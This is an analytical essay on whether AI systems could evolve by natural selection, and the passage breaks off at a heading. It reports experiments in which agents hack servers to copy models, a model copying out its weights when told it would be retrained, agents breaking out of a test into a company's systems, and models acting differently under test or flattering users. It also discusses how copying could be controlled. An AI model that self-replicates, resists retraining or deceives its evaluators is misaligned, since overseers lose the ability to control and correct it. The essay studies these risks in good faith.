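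The OpenLife agents provide examples from outside a simulation. One ran a command using a credential from an unsolicited email before checking the sender, so a stranger's text could change what it did. When another exposed a fraudulent marketplace, its warning reached the rest of the group. The agents also began to record how much they trusted each contact. These records could lower R for harmful text by making agents less likely to act on it, but they could also slow the spread of useful warnings from unfamiliar senders.

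## Do AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection?

AI systems already meet the three conditions for natural selection in a minimal sense. Models differ from each other, new versions resemble the ones they replace, and some models run in far more copies than others. But people do nearly all the copying and decide which models to keep, whereas the programs in Tierra and BFF copied themselves in simulators that allowed it. The relevance of the simulations to AI therefore depends on whether AI systems can copy themselves, what the copies inherit, and who controls the machines.

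Whether AI systems meet these conditions also depends on what counts as a copy. A language model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and a company may run thousands of copies of the same weights at once. An agent consists of weights plus a prompt, stored memories and the software that lets it act, so two agents can have identical weights and still differ.

### Can AI systems copy themselves?

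Most tests of self-copying have given the agent access to the machine it was meant to copy itself to. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) instead told agents to break into a vulnerable server, copy a language model and its supporting software onto it, and start the copy. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests.

| Model running the agent | Model it copied | Success, excluding refusals | Success in all runs |
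| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | itself | 19% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |

The highest score in the table is for copying another model. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models' weights on their own servers, so the Claude and GPT agents copied a Qwen model, whose weights anyone can download. Only the Qwen agents were replicators in the sense used here. The Claude results still show how fast the underlying skills are improving, since Opus 4 came out in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 nine months later.

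Some of the copies made further copies. When Air and colleagues started new runs from successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B, 9% succeeded at the second step and 6% at the third, again excluding refusals. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three others on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after a single prompt. At a success rate of 33% per step, only about one attempt in 27 would complete three steps in a row, so chains like this are probably still unusual.

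The reproduction number, R, depends on both these rates and how many attempts each copy makes. If every copy made a single attempt, R would equal the success rate and all lineages would die out. But a copy can try again, and at the second step's 9% rate, R would exceed 1 if each copy made at least 12 attempts. A successful replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, so 12 attempts might fit into half a day. R would then depend mostly on how many suitable machines the agent can find and how soon somebody shuts it down.

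The experiment provides little evidence about either. Each target had one simple weakness and no defenses, stored its own login details where the agent could find them, and had the expensive processors that language models need. The prompt also named the target. Air and colleagues think that finding such servers on the real internet is probably the main bottleneck, but they didn't test this.

Success rates are higher on easier tests. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xudong Pan and others in which a 32-billion-parameter model copied itself in 70% of runs when it had direct access to the target. They also cite RepliBench, which splits self-replication into 20 kinds of subtask. Given ten attempts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a success rate above 50% on 15 of them, but nobody had it do them in sequence. In *SOCK*, Raizada and Chavarria (2025) also require copies to persist and to work in different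 computing environments. They found significant obstacles, including agents losing track of context.

Language models can also write other programs that replicate. Hintze asked nine leading models to write code that trains a tiny language model to reproduce the same code. Five produced a replicator whose offspring also replicated. None of the eighteen smaller models he ran locally did.

### Do they copy themselves when nobody tells them to?

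A system that can copy itself won't necessarily tend to do so. The distinction hardly matters for a program in BFF, which copies itself whenever its code runs, but a language model may be able to copy itself and never do it.

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure AI agents' tendency to copy themselves. In one setting, the agent managed an overloaded online service and had to keep its response time below 50 milliseconds. The agent could start more instances of itself, but the instructions didn't mention this. The task required two new instances. Each model had ten trials.

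Qwen-2.5-72b and Claude Sonnet 4 both started new instances in every trial, so a test that only measured whether they could copy themselves would have found no difference. But Qwen started more instances than necessary in all ten trials, for a total of 66, while Claude started only the required 20.

Averages can be misleading here because at least 20 of the 38 instances GPT-4o started came from one trial. That was the only trial in which it exceeded the requirement, and the other nine can account for at most 18 instances.

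Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models and concluded that over half show a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication under operational pressure. This seems too strong for the load-balancing test, because adding instances is a normal response to heavy demand, and an agent that starts four when two would do may just be careless. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a similar test and calls the agent's decision to copy "autonomous intent", but a decision that serves the assigned task isn't evidence that the agent has a goal of copying itself. A better test would check whether agents keep making copies when copying doesn't help with the task.

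When the instructions explicitly forbade using additional resources, o4-mini started new instances in two trials instead of nine, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet no longer started any. Claude Sonnet 4 still started them in all ten trials, but never more than the task required. The prohibition conflicted with the task, so we can't tell from these trials whether Claude Sonnet 4 was seeking copies or trying to restore the service.

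Evidence that AI systems copy themselves for the sake of copying is weak. Air and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as success on its self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. They also cite a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then copied its weights out in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. So the behavior can occur in particular situations, but it seems to be rare in ordinary use.

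### Heredity and variation

AI systems have almost perfect heredity if we count only their weights. Copying a file reproduces it exactly, and Hintze points out that a model that replicates this way can't evolve because its copies don't differ. Such a model could still take over a set of machines, but it couldn't get better at doing so.

Most of the variation between models comes from developers, who train new versions and adjust existing ones. But an agent's other parts can vary without anyone touching the weights. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, cite a system that rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory during a continuous run. They propose checking an AI deployment for five properties:

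- It can start new instances by itself.
- Prompts, memories, tools, code or other changeable parts persist and pass to later versions.
- Something changes those parts, such as rewriting or further training.
- Rewards, popularity, survival or other pressures favor some variants.
- It has access to an environment, for example through a browser or cloud computing.

A system could have the first property on this list without the next two. The self-copying Qwen agents are an example. Their copies differed in how the agent had arranged files and startup scripts, but the prompt stayed the same throughout the three-continent chain. We don't know whether any of the differences would persist over several generations or affect how well a copy replicates. Unless they do both, the agents are copying themselves without evolving.

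AI development also differs from typical biological evolution in how traits arise and spread. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, note that companies borrow ideas from competitors, so a model inherits features from many sources, and that engineers make large planned changes rather than small random ones. They think natural selection "loses traction" when lines of descent become tangled. But inheritance from many sources doesn't stop selection. Bacteria also exchange genes between lineages, and this helps antibiotic resistance spread.

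### Differing reproduction

A popular model runs on many servers, and its developer is likely to build the next version on it. An unpopular one may disappear. In this sense, models differ in fitness.

The environment of AI systems consists mostly of people's choices. Developers decide what to train and release, customers decide what to pay for, and regulators can forbid some products. A trait such as reliability raises a model's fitness if customers notice and value it. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, prompts also spread through a rule that someone had set.

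Ordinary AI systems therefore meet the condition, but they depend on others to copy them. People copy a commercial model when they have a reason to, whereas a BFF program copies itself.

### Access to computing resources

Deployed AI systems don't normally have open access to computers. Running a model takes processors that someone owns, and operating systems and user accounts limit what programs can do on them. At the prices Air and colleagues give, renting the hardware costs $5–8 an hour for Qwen3.5-122B and $1–2 an hour for the two smaller models that copied themselves.

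A security flaw can give whoever finds it access to a protected machine. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, the evaluation organization METR found that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. The incident is evidence that agents can gain unauthorized access, but not that they use it to reproduce.

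A population of self-copying AI systems couldn't grow without limit, because the number of suitable machines is finite. Processor time doesn't run out, but programs still compete for it, as they do in the simulations. The population would resemble a world with limited room, where programs must break in or pay for access.

### Computer worms

Self-copying programs can take over real machines without AI. A computer worm is a replicator: a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network, usually through a security flaw. Two worms show how fast a replicator can spread outside a simulation.

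Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released his worm on November 2, 1988. A new copy was supposed to check whether the machine already had one, but about one in seven ignored the result so that administrators couldn't stop the worm with a decoy. Copies therefore piled up on the same machines. Donn Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm* describes a computer at the University of Utah whose load, roughly the number of programs competing for the processor, rose from 5 to 16 in 40 minutes, doubling about every 24 minutes. A few minutes later, the machine couldn't start any new programs, including new copies of the worm.

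The Morris worm reached about 6,000 machines, or a tenth of the internet at the time, according to the usual estimate, which was a rough guess. It slowed because it used up its hosts' processor time and because administrators disconnected machines and fixed the flaws it exploited.

Slammer was much faster. It appeared on January 25, 2003, and exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues, in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), found that the number of infected machines at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds. At least 75,000 machines were vulnerable, and at that rate a single copy would reach 75,000 in about two minutes and 20 seconds. Growth slowed after roughly three minutes because parts of the network couldn't carry so much traffic, but the worm still infected over 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

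Slammer took over only machines with the flaw it exploited, so its growth was limited. It didn't delete other programs, but it crowded out their network traffic, just as the Morris worm left other programs little processor time.

Neither worm evolved. Their copies didn't inherit useful differences, so the worms couldn't adapt when administrators closed the flaws or blocked the traffic. Boudry and Friederich likewise class most computer viruses as replicators that reproduce at different rates but don't mutate. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* mentions some exceptions, viruses written to change their own code. But worms are mostly useful as evidence about takeover, and they aren't good evidence of what selection would do to AI systems over many generations.

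### Would selection make AI selfish?

The best-known argument that natural selection would act on AI systems and favor selfish ones comes from the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Boudry and Friederich summarize it as follows. There will be many AI systems, they will differ in fitness, and developers will retain and copy some of their features more than others, so they will meet Lewontin's conditions. Natural selection typically produces selfish behavior, and altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as between relatives or where others can return a favor. Hendrycks thinks these circumstances are unlikely to protect humans from AIs that surpass them in every way, so he expects the AIs that put their own survival and power first to win.

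#### The comparison with domestication

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions. They object that these conditions are too weak to support the conclusion, because dog breeding meets them too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more offspring than others. Yet breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, partly by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding.

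Boudry and Friederich use Godfrey-Smith's framework of "Darwinian spaces", which places populations along several dimensions, such as how accurately individuals are copied, how smoothly fitness changes with small changes in traits, and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. A population can be a textbook case of Darwinian evolution, a marginal one, or something in between. Boudry and Friederich add another dimension, which is how far intelligent agents direct the process. Agents can direct which variants arise, which variants reproduce, or both, and they consider control over reproduction more important.

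Biologists usually treat human control over reproduction as the test of domestication. By this test, current AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop and release. If AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision, they would "go feral", like escaped animals that choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that competition among feral superintelligent AIs would be very dangerous.

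This criticism of the step from "selection" to "selfishness" seems right. Selection favors whatever makes a type leave more copies, and in a breeding program that depends largely on the breeder's preferences. In the experiment by Cicala and colleagues, simulated programs solved more tasks when the simulator did the copying than when the programs had to copy themselves. But domestication doesn't guarantee safety. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention dogs bred for aggression, and say that an army might breed AI systems for lethality.

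They also suggest, less convincingly, that if intelligent AIs directed their own evolution, the process needn't produce selfishness because it wouldn't be blind. If many AI lineages each improve themselves with great foresight, but nobody controls how often each one copies itself, the lineages that make more copies will still become more common. Foresight prevents this only if someone can also enforce decisions about which lineages reproduce.

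#### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels draw nearly the same distinction but are much more worried. They use "evolvable AI" to mean systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. In their "breeder" scenario, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, whereas in their "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment and people gradually lose control.

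They claim that selfish replication in ecosystem scenarios "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation", even in very simple systems. Tierra's parasites and cheats are good examples, but "reliably" is too strong. In most of the Z80 experiments by Jha and colleagues, programs that stole energy stayed in the minority. The Avida experiments that kept the code of different programs separate produced no parasites like Tierra's. Whether cheating evolves depends on what the rules of the simulation let programs gain from each other.

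Müller, Steels and Szathmáry don't think the breeder scenario is safe either. Farmers bred animals for milk, wool or color, traits that didn't affect whether people could control them. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and a more able system may be harder to control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that AI could evolve faster than organisms because it can pass on what it learns and design its own improvements.

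Müller and colleagues mainly recommend that humans keep central control over the reproduction of AI systems. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says this control must be "absolute and complete". The standard is this high because imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. They also propose treating variants of a model as genetic material and changing selection pressures so that they work against deception.

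The antibiotic argument holds only if the ability to escape is heritable. Shutting down 90% of a population of exact copies leaves the remaining 10% no better at escaping next time, because they differed from the rest only in where they were. If the copies differ in ways they pass on, the same shutdown could favor those that hide well. Strict control over copying is therefore most urgent for agents that can change the parts of themselves that their copies inherit.

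Complete central control also looks impossible for models whose weights are already public. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can copy them, so a central authority can at most control future releases and large concentrations of hardware.

#### The exchange in 2026

Boudry responded in an essay and then in a shorter letter, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in July 2026. He thinks Müller, Steels and Szathmáry overstate how close AI is to uncontrolled evolution. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents produce modified versions of themselves. Boudry points out that this is still breeding, because human-designed coding tests largely determine which agents have offspring.

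Müller and colleagues argued that no central breeder controls which downloadable models get copied, because users, hobbyists and competitors all choose for themselves. Boudry compares this to traditional farming, where thousands of people bred crops and dogs without a common plan. He thinks many different preferences make it less likely that all AI systems will evolve in one dangerous direction. That may be true of the average, but it offers little protection against a few dangerous types. If one of a thousand breeders produces an AI that copies itself well without help, the preferences of the other 999 no longer limit how far it spreads.

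Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that people can test an AI system only by its outward behavior, and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. They also say that deception could give AI systems leverage over people, which might help the systems gain the ability to replicate with inherited variation. As evidence that the threat is near, they cite two studies, describing the result from Pan and others as self-replication without explicit prompting and the result from Air and colleagues as "unauthorized self-copying".

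The second description is misleading because Air and colleagues told their agents to break into machines set up for this purpose and copy themselves. The study is good evidence that AI systems can do this, but it doesn't show that they do it against their operators' wishes. Müller and colleagues do concede that the self-copying so far did not result from evolution.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that breeders have always selected on outward traits, and for millennia did so without knowing any genetics. He also argues that current language models only imitate deceptive people in their training data. In his view, this isn't deception in the biological sense, because whether a deception succeeds doesn't affect whether the model is copied later.

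Part of the disagreement is about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle and want policy to address the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion. Boudry objects that excessive caution also harms people, citing opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops. No experiment on AI evolution can settle how cautious to be. The two sides are closer on policy than their tone suggests, since Boudry also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

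### The factual questions behind the dispute

#### How much copying happens without a human decision?

Both sides agree that control over reproduction separates breeding from an ecosystem, so it would help to measure that control. We could measure what fraction of new AI instances are started by an agent's own decision, and how many of those can start others. An agent that launches ten temporary helpers for a task isn't feral if they all stop when the task ends. Müller and colleagues' scenario requires some lineages to be able to continue after people stop wanting them. Rana and Singh want developers to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and model variants, which would make such lineages easier to detect.

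#### Does selecting for ability reduce control?

Boudry's counterexample is chess computers, which have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence, because a chess program can only choose moves. A general agent that writes code and uses the internet can do much more with its abilities.

But Müller and colleagues haven't shown that ability and controllability conflict in general either. How selection for ability affects controllability depends on how the two correlate among the variants developers choose from. In the simulated market described earlier, selection for short answers had the side effect of making agents much less accurate. In AI development, the correlation could be positive or negative. Boudry cites a claim that newer models score better on alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as people intend, but better scores might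 also come from models detecting that they are being tested.

#### Can breeders see what they are selecting?

A calculation supports Müller and colleagues' worry about rare failures. If a system fails catastrophically once in a million uses, a test of 100,000 uses has about a 90% chance of missing the failure, yet the system would fail about 1,000 times in a billion uses. Dog breeders face the same problem with rare aggression. However, one dangerous dog affects few people, while a flaw in a model's weights is present in every copy of the model.

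Boudry and Friederich argue that an AI that hides its selfishness to pass selection must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This argument holds against deliberate scheming as the origin of selfishness, but selection can also produce misleading behavior in programs that have no motives or goals to hide. In the experiment by Cicala and colleagues, for example, some of the Z80 programs evolved to halt early only while the simulator was testing them, which slightly raised their chances to copy.

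Boudry's claim that a model's copying doesn't depend on successful deception also seems too strong. If customers prefer a model that flatters them, misleading them in this way helps keep it in use. He himself says that selection has made models sycophantic. This doesn't make them selfish in the sense of wanting to survive, but breeding sometimes favors behavior that the breeders wouldn't choose if they understood it.

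#### Could defenders keep feral AI rare?

Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases them. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently, and notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct. Müller and colleagues stress that AI systems share resources with people, so an efficient replicator would eventually take some of what people need.

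The history of viruses and worms is only partly reassuring. Defenders contained Slammer, but by then it had reached most of its potential victims. Current language models copy themselves much more slowly because they have to transfer large files and need special hardware. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes, while Slammer fit into a single network message of about 400 bytes. Hintze also expects that a current large model spreading covertly would be easy to detect because of the computing it needs. Air and colleagues are less confident, since large transfers and busy processors are normal in data centers and the agents varied their methods.

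Parasites can kill many of their hosts without driving them extinct, so the survival of most host species doesn't show that the harm would be small. Selection also doesn't stop a replicator from using up a resource that others depend on. The outcome would depend on whether defenders can find and remove copies faster than new ones appear, which keeps R below 1, and on whether the surviving copies pass on whatever helped them escape.

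## Designing AI systems that do not seek to reproduce

Self-copying AI is easier to keep rare if few systems try to copy themselves. But training a model not to try doesn't necessarily remove its ability to copy itself or prevent others from copying it, so these three problems need to be addressed separately.

### Wanting, being able and being copied

Here, a system wants to copy itself if it chooses actions because it expects them to produce copies, and would choose differently if they no longer did. This doesn't require feelings. A system is able to copy itself if it can produce a working copy with the access it has. It can also multiply because someone or something else copies it.

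| | Wants copies | Can copy itself | Others copy it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BFF replicator | no | yes | no |
| Spiegelman's RNA in the test tube | no | no | yes, an enzyme |
| Qwen agents in the hacking tests | only because the prompt told them to | yes, sometimes | no |
| Commercial language model | little sign of it | increasingly, in tests | yes, its developer |

A system that wants copies of itself will multiply only if it can make them or persuade others to. The ability to copy can be enough on its own, as in BFF. A person can also supply the motive. Air and colleagues distinguish people who deliberately release self-replicating agents from agents that replicate on their own initiative, and they think even people with few resources may soon be able to release such agents. Training a model not to want copies does little to stop these people if they can give it new instructions or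 retrain it.

An AI system's ability to replicate is also easier to test than its motive to do so. According to Air and colleagues, past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies listed autonomous replication as a capability that requires safeguards.

### Takeover without motives

Self-copying programs take over simulated worlds, but it doesn't follow that capable AI systems, which are also programs, will come to want copies of themselves. Nothing in a BFF replicator represents copying as an aim, so we can't infer from its success which aims a more capable program would have.

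The simulations don't show that capability leads to copying. The two-byte replicators that emerged with the Intel 8080's instructions can do almost nothing except copy. In the Z80 soup with polynomial tasks, the first replicators displaced programs that could calculate.

Selection could in principle produce a desire to reproduce. If agents made plans, and those that planned to copy themselves left more copies that did the same, this tendency would spread. But the programs in Tierra, Avida and BFF don't plan, and the language-model agents that chose to reproduce had reproduction on a list of permitted actions. The idea is plausible, but these experiments don't test it.

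The simulations show that one replicator can take over a population even when most members don't copy themselves. In the doubling example, one replicator and its copies outnumbered a million non-replicators after 20 steps. The others' restraint didn't slow it, because its growth depended on how often it copied itself and how often it lost copies. To slow it down, the other systems would have to do something more, such as detecting and removing copies.

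This result depends on two conditions:

- **The exception must be heritable.** Suppose an unusual prompt makes one agent start ten copies of itself, but the copies don't receive the prompt. There are then eleven agents, and the growth stops.
- **The exception needs open access.** Otherwise it has nowhere to put its copies.

Unlimited growth isn't necessary, and neither are non-depleting resources.

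### How many unauthorized copies would there be?

Perfect restraint in every instance of every model seems unrealistic, so it helps to know what happens when it occasionally fails. Suppose that one unauthorized copy appears per generation, through an accident or because somebody releases it. Each copy lasts for one generation and leaves R direct copies on average. The expected number in the next generation is then

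next number = R × current number + 1

If R is below 1, the number settles at 1/(1 − R). At R = 0.9, this is 10.

| R | After 20 generations | After 100 generations | Long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 18 | 63 | 100 |
| 1 | 20 | 100 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 57 | about 138,000 | no limit |

"No limit" means that the formula contains none. In reality, the number of suitable machines would eventually limit growth.

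The same mathematics describes other chain reactions. *Emergence* (2025) applies it to sand piles, where R is the average number of grains that one rolling grain sets in motion. Most chains end almost immediately and a few become long, which the average does not show.

Below R = 1, the population depends on new escapes. Halving the number of escapes halves the population, and if escapes stop altogether, a population with R = 0.9 halves about every seven generations. Above R = 1, reducing escapes mostly delays growth. At R = 1.1, cutting them from one per generation to one every ten generations delays growth by about 24 generations on average. Each escape then has an 18% chance of starting a lasting lineage, as calculated earlier.

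Making models less likely to copy themselves reduces the number of escapes, while security and shutdowns reduce R, the average number of new copies each escaped copy makes. Both help, but when some escapes are inevitable, the number of copies stays bounded only if R is below 1.

### Copying as a means to another goal

A system might copy itself for reasons unrelated to selection. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) argues that, without special precautions, a robot whose only goal is to win chess games will try to break into other machines and "make copies of itself".

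*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) explains why a robot built to win games would have reason to copy itself. It can't win if somebody unplugs it or its hardware fails. Damage is usually local, so having copies elsewhere makes the loss of any one less serious. Several copies may also achieve more than one. Each would still protect itself, because it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's.

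The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues more generally, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, including survival and resources. He calls this instrumental convergence. He adds that for software that can copy itself exactly, preserving one particular instance may matter less than preserving its goals. In an extreme case, a superintelligent AI could eventually gain the resources of many galaxies by building and launching one successful self-reproducing space probe.

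This argument requires an agent that has goals and looks ahead, but not a population, mutation or selection. The simulations have all three but no such agents, so they aren't evidence for or against it. Goal-directed copying and selection could still combine in practice. If an agent copies itself to protect its goal, and the copies inherit the goal, they also inherit the reason to copy. Other systems' restraint would not stop this copying from spreading.

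#### How many copies would the goal justify?

Protection against destruction is by itself a reason to make a few copies rather than as many as possible. Suppose each copy has an independent 10% chance of being destroyed. The chance that at least one survives is 90% with one copy, 99% with two, and 99.9% with three. If achieving the goal is worth 100 units and each extra copy uses resources worth one unit, the second copy is worth making because it adds 9 units of expected value, but the third isn't because it adds only 0.9.

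Even an AI with a limited goal may keep acquiring resources unless doing so has a downside. Bostrom gives the example of an AI that wants to make 32 paperclips and then keeps acquiring resources to check that it really has made 32. Each check is worth less than the last, but if checking has no downside for the AI and it has no better use for its time, it never has a reason to stop. Some goals also give copies more to do. An AI that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible benefits from every additional processor, so its reason to copy itself doesn't weaken after the first few backups.

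#### Is it rational to pursue whatever would be useful?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he doesn't try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. An AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would likewise be irrational to accumulate resources first, because that would delay the delivery.

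Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly selected desires and asks which choices those desires would make rational. He finds a bias toward choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires or give it more options later. He doesn't find a general bias toward survival or acquiring resources.

This weakens the claim that nearly any intelligent system will try to copy itself, but it doesn't settle whether real AI systems will. Developers don't select goals at random, as Gallow acknowledges. His three biases might also sometimes favor copying, because a backup with the same desires preserves those desires and leaves less to chance. Whether an agent has a good reason to copy itself seems to depend on its task, the resources copying requires and its alternatives.

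Bostrom thinks expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that lack easy ways to acquire resources or that have equally powerful competitors. Omohundro describes the drives as tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them. He recommends building systems with cooperative goals and backing these up with laws and enforcement.

We can test for instrumental copying by giving an agent a task that a copy would help it complete. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a scenario in which an automatic process repeatedly scales down the services that an agent is supposed to keep running. If the agent copied itself in this scenario, that would be evidence of instrumental reasoning, not of a desire for copies for their own sake.

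### When AI systems design their successors

Even if people decide which systems run, AI systems may increasingly design the candidates. Harris models this case with a branching tree of possible programs. Each program proposes successors, which needn't resemble it. The probability of each successor depends on how the program works, so people can't control it. People control fitness, which in the model means the computing power they allocate to a program's descendants.

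A program's own fitness is not enough to predict how well its line will do. For example, program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. After one generation, A's line is twice as large as B's, but after three generations B's line is ahead, at 3.4 to 3. Harris calls the long-run growth factor of a line its lineage exponent.

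In this model, average fitness falls forever if every program designs a slightly worse successor, because people can only choose among the programs that exist.

#### When does fitness reach its maximum?

Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as its parent and produces only locked copies.

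Suppose a program has a fitness of 2, but 90% of its successors have a fitness of 1 and never improve. The other 10% are locked copies. The locked copies double in number every generation while the others stay constant, so the locked share rises from 10% after one generation to 64% after five and 98% after ten. If the program's designs ever lead to a better program, the better program produces its own locked copies, which take over in the same way.

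A weaker condition is that every program has at least a chance η of producing a successor no less fit than itself. This puts a lower bound on the long-run growth rate, but average fitness may keep rising and falling. Locking alone isn't enough either. If fitness has no upper limit, each program that sets a new fitness record may also produce many useless successors. With η = 0.1, these could repeatedly make up almost 90% of the population.

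A system can also be very fit without being useful to people. Harris shows that if usefulness is bounded and changes smoothly with fitness, its expected value converges to its value at maximum fitness. That value may be low, and even a high average doesn't rule out a catastrophe if a single bad system can cause one.

#### Why selection can favor deception

To model deception, Harris treats fitness as the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from misleading the people who allocate computing power. He assumes that programs inherit the two parts independently. Under the conditions for convergence, both parts then approach their maximum, because a program that is capable and deceptive receives more computing power than one that is only capable.

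Deception can spread quickly. If deceptive programs get 20% more computing power but are otherwise equal to the rest, they can grow from 1% of the population to half of it in about 25 generations. They don't need to understand why they succeed, or to want successors.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that deception gives programs a selective advantage. If evaluators catch deception often enough and cut off the computing power of the programs responsible, selection works against it. Deception might also take effort away from useful work. The model leaves out these possibilities, along with communication between AI systems and how the systems might react to what people do.

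### Would objective criteria help?

Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on a well-defined task rather than by human judgment. He concedes that programs may still evolve to exploit the scoring rule, which AI researchers call reward hacking. But without a human judge, there is no selection specifically for deceiving one.

Some research on language models supports his concern about human approval. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a bidding experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents that rewrote their own instructions came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. They also cite a study by El and Zou in which models trained to win an audience's approval behaved more harmfully.

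But an objective rule is not enough by itself. In the market that charged for tokens, the simulator only counted tokens, and accuracy still fell to 10%. In Harris's terms, fitness approached its maximum while usefulness was close to zero. The market that fined errors had an equally objective rule, but that rule measured something a customer would want, and accuracy rose to 94%.

*Economy of Minds* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about markets. In its market, language-model agents bid for the right to act and drop out when they become insolvent. Agents that bid more than their work is worth lose money, while useful agents with lower bids can accumulate it. Bankruptcy therefore selects useful specialists, whereas in the token market it selected nearly useless agents. But the proof assumes that payoffs are bounded and don't change over time, and it equates usefulness with payoff.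 If the payoff left out accuracy, the same mechanism would select inaccurate agents.

An automatic test can also select for behavior that resembles deception, as with the Z80 programs that halted early only during the test. Harris is probably right that objective criteria reduce the pressure to flatter people, but they don't remove the pressure to behave differently under test. Evaluators therefore need to make tests hard to distinguish from normal use.

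### Comparing the design choices

Developers and operators can limit copying in at least four ways. Each has a rough equivalent in the simulations.

| Design choice | Closest evidence | What remains untested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only an outside party makes copies | Z80 programs solved more tasks when the simulator copied them | whether a capable system could influence the party that copies it |
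| Copies are exact and inherit no changes | Hintze's models kept replicating without mutation but could no longer adapt | agents whose memories and files change after copying |
| Computing is metered | Z80 replicators persisted when every instruction used energy | one budget for a system and all its copies |
| Memory is protected | newborn programs in Tierra and Avida displaced others without overwriting them | programs that search for flaws in the protection |

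#### Copying by an outside party

This option is closest to what Müller and colleagues mean by human control over reproduction. It may work even if some systems acquire the code for copying themselves. In BFF, canceling certain interactions prevented takeovers, although replicators still appeared. But the simulator did the canceling, and BFF programs can't persuade or hack the simulator.

AI systems that don't copy themselves are still subject to selection if something else copies them, because the copier determines which versions spread. In Spiegelman's test tubes, an enzyme copied whatever RNA it recognized, and the RNA lost its genes. A company that copies its most profitable agents without checking their work could see a similar loss in the quality of that work.

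#### Exact copies

Exact copying prevents adaptation but not takeover, as the Slammer worm showed. Selection among the types that already exist also continues.

The main benefit of exact copying is that a lineage with R below 1 stays below 1 unless its environment changes. Suppose there are ten unauthorized copies with R = 0.9. They make nine new copies per generation, and one more arrives from outside, which keeps the total at ten. If one in 1,000 new copies has a heritable change that raises R to 1.1, such a change occurs about every 110 generations. Each changed lineage has an 18% chance of surviving, so a growing lineage would start after about 630 generations on average. With exact copying, no growing lineage would start this way.

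For an agent, exact copying has to cover more than the weights. A new instance would also need to start with the original prompt, tools and memory, rather than versions its parent had changed. The drawback is that agents couldn't pass on useful things they had learned.

#### Metered computing

Requiring programs to use energy to compute slows copying only if copies can't easily get that energy. In the Z80 soup, every program received 24 units of energy per epoch, so each new copy increased the total its lineage received. Tierra's equal slices of processor time had the same effect. An operator could instead make a system and all its copies share one fixed supply of computing power. Ten copies would then each get a tenth of that supply, and copying would not increase the total. Neither simulation tested such a rule.

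The budget has to be enforceable, because a system that breaks into somebody else's machine can run there without using any of its budget. The choice of what to charge for also matters, since the token market was in effect a metering scheme too.

#### Protected memory

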